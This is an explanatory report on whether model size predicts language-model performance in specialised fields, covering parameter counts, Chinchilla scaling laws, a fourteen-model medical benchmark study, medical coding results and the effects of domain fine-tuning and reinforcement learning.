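# Does model size predict performance in specialised domains? General-purpose and domain-tuned language models in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance

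## What do model size, general-purpose and domain-tuned mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The best-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, meaning their developers train and tune them for whatever a user may ask. Other developers build domain-tuned models, with extra training for a whole field such as medicine, or task-tuned models, with extra training for one narrow job such as sorting insurance claims into categories. Both kinds are usually much smaller than frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models of their date. Hospitals, banks and laboratories choosing a model need to know whether this smaller size is a disadvantage, but the published answers conflict. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because people use "size" and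 "specialised" to mean several different things.

### Parameters and training compute

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside it. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) defines them as "learnable variables or weights". Parameter counts rose steeply at first. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion and GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 1.8 trillion.

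Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters. The active count largely determines the cost of running the model, while the total count seems to matter more for what it can recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download their parameters, on obscure facts such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for about 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for about 41%.

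Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of it used to go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Erdil notes that pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore double it by doubling either number. Meta used more compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B by training it on more text, while keeping the size at 70 billion parameters.

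For some years, training compute was a fair proxy for capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more of it consistently gave a stronger model. Developers have since put far more effort into the stages after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but a lower index score (137 against 149). The test settings differed between models, so a gap of a few points may mean little, but the 12-point gap between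 GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

### Why the largest model is hard to identify

The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of indicators that covers basic facts about the model, including its size. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training compute among the matters on which companies are most opaque. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates. Our World in Data lists several ways to estimate compute, based on the model's known size and data, the hardware and length of the training run, the budget, or the model's benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores cannot be used to test whether compute predicts those scores.

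The usual clues to a model's size are its price and speed. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30. From these figures and a model of hardware costs, Erdil guessed that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, and warned that the guess could easily be off by a factor of two. Prices from different dates are an even less reliable guide to size, because *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

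Li reasoned that storing facts takes parameters, so a model's score on obscure questions should roughly indicate its size. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. The results show that people outside the companies can't determine these sizes precisely. Li's current estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, while an earlier version of the paper gave 9.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the original code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised the scores of small models and so inflated the estimates for large ones. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. With both problems fixed, their estimate was 1.5 trillion, which they present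 as evidence that the method is fragile, not as the true size. The estimate also depends on how often a model declines to answer, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8, which declines more often than its predecessors, comes out at only 236 billion.

In practice, "the largest model" often means the most expensive one on a company's price list, which may not be the largest. OpenAI charges more for "Pro" versions of its models, but Li found that the Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each recalled only about one percentage point more of the obscure facts than the standard version. GPT-5.4 Pro was the exception, at 5.5 points ahead. The most likely explanation is that Pro models have further tuning and more time to reason, with little or no extra size. A test that compares a Pro model with the standard one may therefore be measuring the effect of thinking time. Firm evidence about size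 has to come mainly from open-weight models, or from developers who disclose what they built.

### Ways to specialise a model

Straight after pretraining a model merely continues text; given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Instruction tuning cures this by training the model on examples of requests and good answers across many subjects, and it is a large part of what makes a general-purpose assistant. Specialisation starts from some existing model, the base model, and takes one or more of four forms:

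- Continued pretraining is more next-token training on a field's own text. A developer might run an open-weight model through several million medical abstracts.
- Supervised fine-tuning is training on labelled examples of the answers wanted. Google made Med-PaLM 2, a medical question-answering model, in this way from its general model PaLM 2.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. With code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass.
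- Adding search or tools leaves the parameters alone. A chatbot might look up the current drug label before it gives a dose.

Developers instead pretrained some early specialist models from scratch on text from each model's field. PubMedBERT and BioGPT used biomedical text, and BloombergGPT used a mix of financial and general text.

Instruction tuning and supervised fine-tuning use much the same technique, but in this report instruction tuning covers many subjects and supervised fine-tuning covers a single field or job. General-purpose models also get specialist training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A frontier model has therefore already had a lot of specialist practice in some fields, and probably much less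 in others.

Careful prompting can also provide some of the benefits of tuning. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed GPT-4's input but not its parameters. For each medical exam question, their method, Medprompt, found similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with worked reasoning that GPT-4 had written earlier. It then combined the answers from several runs, each with the options in a different order. GPT-4 scored over 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model of the day.

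### Two rival expectations

That experiment is part of an ongoing debate. One side expects large, broadly trained models to perform best in every domain. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) states the underlying idea that AI developers use many methods, but these mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a model trained on medicine, law, statistics and plain English together should reason better about a patient than one trained mainly on medical abstracts, and each new generation of general models should outperform the specialist models built on the previous one. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, interviewed about medical AI in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), observes that general models often outperform "smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in specialist data.

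Advocates of domain-specific training expect models to need specialist data to perform well in specialist fields. Much of what specialists know never reaches the public web, such as hospital records, a bank's own categories and experienced reviewers' unwritten judgements. Adding parameters cannot supply information that is missing from the training text. Results from earlier models give this view some support. Nori and colleagues grant that pretraining on a field's text gave the first generation of language models an "unambiguous advantage", though they doubted that it still held for models of GPT-4's scale.

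Expert-labelled data helped GPT-4 in Medprompt, so the result is a less clear win for scale than it looks, although its paper stresses that the method uses no medical expertise. The prompt included similar questions with correct answers from the exam's own training set, but GPT-4's parameters were not trained on them for this purpose. The two expectations are compatible when a developer gives expert data to a very large model, but they conflict when the specialist model is small. Li distinguishes skills, which newer models store in fewer parameters than older ones did, from facts, which still need as many parameters as before. On that view, a small model could master a field's procedures but lack the capacity to store its facts, unless a search tool supplied them.

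### Three comparisons that people often confuse

The best way to measure the effect of size is to compare a large model with a small one from the same developer and generation. The two usually share most of their training data and methods, so size is the main difference between them. This is the only one of the three comparisons that isolates size, though it does so imperfectly. Developers often train the small model on the large one's output, a practice known as distillation, so the small model's score partly depends on the large model. They may also train the two models on different amounts of text.

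Comparing a tuned model with its own base model isolates the effect of tuning. Both have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so if testers prompt them in the same way, any difference in score comes from the extra training. Almost any tuning looks impressive against a raw pretrained model, which has not yet learned to answer questions, but a version with general instruction tuning is a harder comparison. Even a tuned model that scores much higher than its base can still score far below a frontier model.

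Buyers mostly want to compare a frontier model with a specialist product, meaning a finished tool for one profession. Spichak describes one such comparison, in which Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues tested two clinical tools (UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence) against three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). This kind of test can show which product gave better answers when tested, but not why, because the products differ in size, tuning, search, sources and hidden instructions all at once. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, prefers OpenEvidence partly for its layout and references, which are not properties of the underlying model. The result therefore cannot prove that domain tuning fails if the specialist product loses, or that size does not matter if it wins.

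### How the tests keep score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It suits exams but is misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital notes mention a drug reaction, and a model flags 80 notes, 60 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 94%, but a model that flagged nothing would get 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right (60 of 80, or 75%), and recall is the share of real cases the model finds (60 of 100, or 60%). F1 is a kind of average of the two that falls sharply when either is low. It is 0.67 for this model and 0 for one that flags nothing.

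AUROC applies when a model gives each case a score, such as a probability of fraud. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which graders prefer one model's answer to another's, so it depends on the opponent as much as on the model. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same models agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. If two tests produce rankings of five models that differ only in the order of two adjacent models, Spearman's rank correlation, a common version, is 0.9.

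An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. This works well for short factual answers. Li checked a sample by hand and put the judge's error rate at 0.1 to 0.2%. Grading long answers depends more on the grader's preferences. Oermann's team used a panel of three AI models as judges, and Spichak reports that peer reviewers worried the panel would favour the frontier models. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and three physicians rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. Human graders have preferences too, and Ghassemi suspects that fluent, conversational answers gave the frontier models an edge.

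Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can let the model recall answers instead of working them out. Contamination was OpenEvidence's main complaint about the benchmarks in that study. Outsiders can rarely rule it out, because the companies do not disclose their training data either. Holding some questions back is at best a partial defence. Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset while they designed their prompts, which guards against fitting the prompts to the test, but those questions could still have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. New questions are safer as long as they remain unpublished.

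## How well does model size predict scores on specialist tests?

### What the scaling formula predicts

The belief that larger models should perform better is based on a regular pattern in pretraining. Developers track a model's progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token.

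Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is a penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β is a penalty for training on too little text. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, ten times as many parameters cut the size penalty by a little over half, and ten times as much text cuts the data penalty by a little under half.

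Training compute is roughly C = 6ND operations. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For the same compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot:

| | 7 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
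|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 6.3 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Size penalty | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.084 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.96 | 1.94 |

The small model has a tenth of the parameters but is trained on almost eleven times as much text, and its predicted loss is only 0.02 worse. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the larger model in this example, named it Chinchilla and compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with about the same compute but on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, which was over 7 points better than Gopher. So even in 2022, parameter count was a poor guide to performance unless you also knew how much text a model had been trained on.

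The exact numbers are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) give losses of 2.03 and 1.97 for the two models in the example, which nearly triples the gap. Under the original constants, a 7-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla by training on about 40 trillion tokens, but under the corrected ones it never could, because its size alone would keep its loss at 2.00 or above.

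Both calculations go far beyond the original experiments, which stopped at 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. The formula's general finding, that more training text can partly make up for fewer parameters, is more reliable than any specific figure it produces.

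The formula also implies a best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget because α and β are nearly equal. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the example has over 2,000. The 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the compute used for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately go far past it to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

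### Why a lower loss may not mean a higher test score

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a tiny part of that text is relevant to a question about drug interactions. Test scores also respond unevenly to better prediction. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so its probabilities can improve for a long time before its score changes. And pretraining loss doesn't reflect any later tuning.

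Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study to see whether scores improved smoothly enough, as loss fell, to predict large models' results from those of small ones. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

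The results also depended on which text researchers used to measure loss. They need a common sample to compare models trained on different collections. With ordinary web text as the sample, models trained on two public collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With computer code as the sample, the models trained on C4 appeared to score much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the sample changed which collection looked better. A low loss on web pages may therefore be a weak sign of competence in pathology or accounting.

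The 39% is the share of tasks whose gains developers could have forecast from small models. Size may help on many more, since a task on which scores jump suddenly counts as a failure of prediction even though larger models do far better on it. The evidence comes from only two earlier projects, one of which used models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

Some of the irregularity may come from poorly tuned training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With four combinations per size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The paper also relies on an earlier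 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, which is rarely, if ever, true of rival companies' models. The scaling law therefore gives good reason to expect a developer's large model to beat its small one, but much less reason to expect one company's 400-billion-parameter model to beat another's 9-billion-parameter model.

### Fourteen models on four medical tests

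The most useful recent test of both comparisons comes from medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 questions to fourteen models in September 2026. The questions came from four public sets:

- MedQA, the US licensing-exam set, has 1,273 test questions, mostly about a described patient.
- MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and each of the 1,000 questions used turns on a single fact.
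- PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a study and asks whether it supports a claim, with yes, no or maybe as the possible answers (500 questions).
- MedBullets has 303 clinical cases written for doctors preparing for later stages of the US exam.

The researchers took a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. Google's pair was MedGemma 4B and 27B, two open-weight models tuned for medicine, and the other developers' models were general-purpose. OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team do not disclose the sizes of their larger models in this set, so the researchers added an open-weight model of known size from each. They included no Claude or Gemini models, so the results are more informative about models below the frontier than about frontier models.

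The larger model led by 8.7 percentage points on average. The lead was 13.4 points on MedBullets, 10.8 on MedMCQA and 8.8 on MedQA, but only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where the abstract contains the answer and careful reading matters more than recall. The table shows the lead for each pair, including the two extra models. The last column is for a version of the test without answer choices. That version leaves out PubMedQA.

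| Smaller and larger model | Total parameters (billions) | Larger model's lead, with choices (points) | Larger model's lead, without choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21, undisclosed | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B | 21, 117 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro | 284, 1,600 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9, undisclosed | 5.5 | 14.3 |
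| Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 35B | 9, 35 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick | 8, 400 | 18.7 | 23.3 |
| Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3 | 8, 675 | 10.4 | 15.9 |
| MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B | 4, 27 | 6.6 | 9.7 |

The 8.7-point average probably overstates the effect of size. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024 and Llama 4 Maverick nine months later, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is almost a year newer than GPT-OSS 20B, so in those pairs the larger model also benefits from better methods. In the five pairs in the table with published sizes and release dates no more than about a month apart, the larger model leads by an average of 4.9 points. The 8.7-point average also comes from only six pairs. It is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.02), but not after the strictest correction for the number of tests in the paper (p = 0.068).

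The DeepSeek tie is the oddest result. Nananukul and Kejriwal's own list of sizes gives V4 Flash less than a fifth of V4 Pro's parameters, yet they attribute the tie to Flash being a speed-optimised variant and not a substantially smaller model. A likelier explanation is that the tests are too easy to show a difference between the two. All twelve of the study's main models got the same 47% of the questions right and the same 3.5% wrong, so only about half the questions could affect the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the 107 questions that every model had missed and judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or disputable in 65 of them.

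Small models' scores differed more from one another than from those of larger models in the same family. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, although they are almost the same size. That 24.4-point gap is wider than the gap between the small and large models in any same-family pair. A hospital that can only run a small model on its own machines therefore has more to gain from choosing the right small model than from finding a way to run a large one.

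### What happens without the answer choices

The researchers then removed the answer choices from the 2,576 questions outside PubMedQA, and an LLM judge graded the free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. On these questions the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points and widened in all six pairs. In percentage points, then, the multiple-choice format had made the small models look closer to the large ones than they were. The gap does not widen when one compares odds, because the large models were already close to the top of the scale when they had the choices.

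The two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy without the answer choices, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the choices. Removing the choices may also have hurt some models partly by leading them to answer without working through the case. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with the choices and about 180 without them, counting both the prompt and the answer. The three models whose accuracy fell furthest, Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemmas, were also the three that cut their token use by a factor of roughly nine or more. Shorter reasoning cannot explain all of the losses, because DeepSeek V4 Pro still used about 1,000 tokens per question and lost 28.9 points.

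Larger models might also score higher because they have memorised more of these public questions. To check, the researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.87). On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest.

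Follow-up checks mostly suggest that this result, which looks like contamination, has another explanation. An AI rater examined 120 successful reconstructions and found that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the answer choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. None contained a distinctive detail of the original. When the researchers gave models the first half of a question and asked for the rest, naming the dataset didn't change how closely they reproduced it. Questions that only the larger model in a pair got right were also 6.5 points harder for it to reconstruct than its average question. Memory may still raise every model's score a little, since a model can remember the right option without remembering the question, but it probably doesn't explain why larger models score higher.

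Small models were usually cheaper, but not always. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32 per thousand correct answers, against $3.29 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and was about one point less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.08 but scored 21 points below the human experts. Qwen 3.5 9B cost $1.09, more than the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick ($0.88), because it wrote so much before answering. A majority vote of all six small models scored 85.1%, below V4 Flash alone (86.8%). These prices are for hosted services, and a hospital running its own hardware would have different costs.

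### Ranking the models by size

Twelve of the fourteen models have published sizes, so we can check how well size alone predicts their ranking. The table lists these twelve from largest to smallest, with their accuracy on two of the tests.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | MedQA (%) | MedQA rank | PubMedQA (%) | PubMedQA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 94.4 | 1 | 76.0 | 10 |
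| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 88.8 | 8 | 77.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 89.9 | 7 | 80.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 | 94.0 | 2 | 77.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 90.6 | 6 | 78.4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 | 91.9 | 4.5 | 80.6 | 3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 | 92.0 | 3 | 77.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 85.3 | 10 | 75.0 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 | 91.9 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 1.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 77.4 | 11 | 77.0 | 9 |
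| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 67.5 | 12 | 77.8 | 5.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 | 85.6 | 9 | 74.8 | 12 |

Spearman's rank correlation between model size and score is 0.85 on MedMCQA, 0.80 on MedBullets, 0.61 on MedQA and 0.23 on PubMedQA. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's ranks by size and by score. Mistral Large 3, for example, is second by size and eighth on MedQA, so it adds 36 to S for that test. S is 111 on MedQA and 218.5 on PubMedQA, where the correlation also includes a small correction for ties.

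These figures are rough because they come from only twelve models. A 95% interval for the MedQA correlation runs from under 0.1 to almost 0.9, and leaving out just Qwen 3.5 9B and Mistral Large 3 would raise the correlation to 0.75.

Qwen 3.5 9B is the ninth-largest model but ties for fourth place on MedQA. It is newer than six of the eight models above it in the table. It also ran with its reasoning mode on and used about 5,700 tokens per question, while the other models with recorded token counts used between 1,600 and 2,600. Turning that mode off lowers its score by about 3 points across the four tests.

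Mistral Large 3 ranks low on MedQA, but the models in third to eighth place all score within about 3 points of one another, so its rank exaggerates how far behind it is. It ranks third on MedMCQA. Llama 3.1 8B, in last place, is the oldest model in the study.

On PubMedQA, the models score between 74.8% and 80.8%, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. These scores are too close to separate the models reliably, so the low correlation between size and score on this test doesn't show that size is irrelevant to reading research.

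Total parameters also predicted scores better than active parameters did. Ordering the models by total parameters gives a correlation of 0.61 on MedQA and 0.85 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.45 and 0.71 for active parameters. Li found that total parameters were also the better predictor of performance on obscure facts.

### Medical coding and medical writing

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on a clerical task rather than exam questions: assigning codes from a standard classification used in primary care. For each of 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, such as "dor coluna" (back pain), the models were given a list of results from a search engine and had to choose the best code or none. Taking the first search result gave an F1 of 0.80, and the best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87.

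The paper's statistics show that size correlates with performance among open-weight models both up to 30 billion parameters (rank correlation 0.88) and above that size (0.68). The correlation among the larger models is statistically significant (p = 0.04) even though there are only nine of them, so the figures don't support the paper's description of it as very weak.

The benefit of a larger model shrinks above 30 billion parameters. The seven models below that size have F1 scores ranging from 0.05 to 0.84, while the nine above it all score between 0.83 and 0.86. Llama 3.1 405B is 15 times the size of Gemma 3 27B but scores less than 0.01 higher. Size still predicts which model will score higher, but the difference is too small to matter to most buyers.

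Much of the weakest models' poor performance had little to do with medicine. Llama 3.2 1B, which scored lowest, gave its answer in the requested format only 1.5% of the time. The search engine had also done most of the work of finding the codes before any model saw the question. If models had to recall the codes unaided, scores might keep rising with size well beyond 30 billion parameters. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 30-billion mark is probably out of date.

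*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) examines models that write longer answers. It mainly compares eleven decoding rules, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, on translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captioning. Excluding the image models, size was strongly correlated with quality among general-purpose models. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, was 0.78, which means that the larger model did better in roughly nine pairs out of ten.

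That result covers only models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with 100 examples per task. The researchers also compared only the best model in each size class for each task, which leaves out weak large models and strong small ones that didn't come first. They scored quality by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference answer, so a summary can score well even if it gives the wrong dose. Still, the pattern fits the coding study, where size also mattered most among small models.

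### Capability per parameter over time

Size predicts scores less well when a comparison mixes models from different years. Among the twelve models in the table, release date predicts the order on MedQA about as well as size does (rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.61). On MedMCQA, size is a much better predictor than release date (0.85 and 0.52). MedMCQA's questions each test a single fact, so this is consistent with Li's view that models still need as many parameters as before for facts, but not for skills. The MedBullets results fit that view less well, because its questions are clinical cases like those in MedQA, yet size predicts scores on it almost as well as on MedMCQA.

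Newer small models can roughly match or beat much larger models from 2023 on MedQA. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% in 2026 with about one two-hundredth as many parameters, based on Erdil's estimate of GPT-4's size. MedGemma 4B, which is smaller than Qwen 3.5 9B, came within a point of GPT-4. Llama 2 70B, also from 2023, scored 62.5%, below every model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, including Llama 3.1 8B.

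The gains were much smaller on the other tests with older scores. Qwen 3.5 9B scored about the same as GPT-4 on MedMCQA (74.1% against 73.7%) and PubMedQA (80.8% against 81.2%).

Part of the improvement on MedQA may come from exam technique or from contamination, since the questions have been public for years. Without the answer choices, Qwen 3.5 9B got 55.2% of the MedQA questions right, 15 points below Qwen 3.7 Plus, although the two were less than 3 points apart with the choices. There are no matching 2023 scores without choices, so it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain without them. But even if Qwen 3.5 9B has only equalled GPT-4, doing so at a two-hundredth of the size is a large improvement per parameter.

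Several changes in training probably explain this. Developers now train small models on far more text per parameter. They also choose better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as data quality rises, presumably because the model learns more from each token. Training after pretraining has improved too, as Anthropic's figures for its Sonnet models suggest. The scaling formula includes none of these changes, since its constants describe one dataset and the training methods of 2022.

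Some small models are trained on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation, so some of the progress in small models may depend on continued progress in large ones. A small model that matches last year's frontier model is therefore weak evidence that developers could have done without the larger model.

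## Does domain tuning beat general instruction tuning on the same base model?

A developer can turn one pretrained model into a general assistant, a medical model, or a general assistant with medical training on top. Researchers have mostly compared such models in medicine. The medical models of 2023 and 2024 rarely beat the general models they came from, but several medical models of 2026 do, usually by modest margins and by much more on tests that resemble their training.

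### What each kind of training changes

*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) took a model of 0.1 billion parameters through each stage of tuning in turn. Over some 24,000 steps of continued pretraining on medical web text, the model's perplexity halved from 27.3 to 13.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and roughly equals the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The model became much better at predicting medical text but still scored close to the floor on MedQA. Its gains came on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies the answer.

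Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in each reference answer, so the model learns the answer's layout, length and tone along with its facts. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the method gives a stock phrase the same weight as the one figure or decision that matters.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, not a reference answer. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a medical model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the answer matches the right option. For open-ended questions, an LLM judge checks the answer against a rubric, a list of clinical points that a good answer should cover.

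Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues showed this with an invented drug, AHA-Medicine. They asked models to name the most powerful medicine of 2026, and gave half the reward for naming AHA-Medicine and the full reward for also recognising it as fictitious. With reinforcement learning alone, the model received no reward because it never produced the name. With supervised fine-tuning on answers that named the drug, followed by reinforcement learning, the model reached half the reward but did not improve further.

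Mixing those reference answers directly into reinforcement learning also failed, because the updates were too small for unlikely tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises a token's probability p in proportion to ∇log p. The mixed method's update is proportional to A × p × ∇log p, where A measures how far the answer's score is above the group's average. A token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets about a thousandth of the update, although unfamiliar tokens are the ones the model most needs to learn. Chen and colleagues' method, OnePO, cancels the extra p for tokens with a probability below 0.1. It also discards a reference answer once one of the model's own answers scores at least as well. With both changes, the model received the full reward.

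### How tuning can do harm

Fine-tuning a model only on medical questions can weaken its other abilities, because nothing in the training maintains them. Li and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B, a small general model, separately on financial calculations, medical exam questions and legal rulings. They also tested a gentler method that starts by tuning a copy of the model as a teacher. This tuning gives extra weight to tokens to which the original assigned low probability, and penalises large departures from the original's probabilities. The original model then generates its own answers and is trained towards the teacher's probabilities at each token. The general score in the table is the average of three broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

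| Field | Field score: untuned | Plain tuning | Gentler tuning | General score: untuned | Plain tuning | Gentler tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

Plain tuning lowered the model's general score by 6 to 7 points. The gentler method recovered most of that loss, but it scored about 2 points lower in the field and took 1.7 times the computing time. The same untuned model's general score varies between rows, so differences of about a point mean little. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so part of each gain in the field comes from practice with one test's format.

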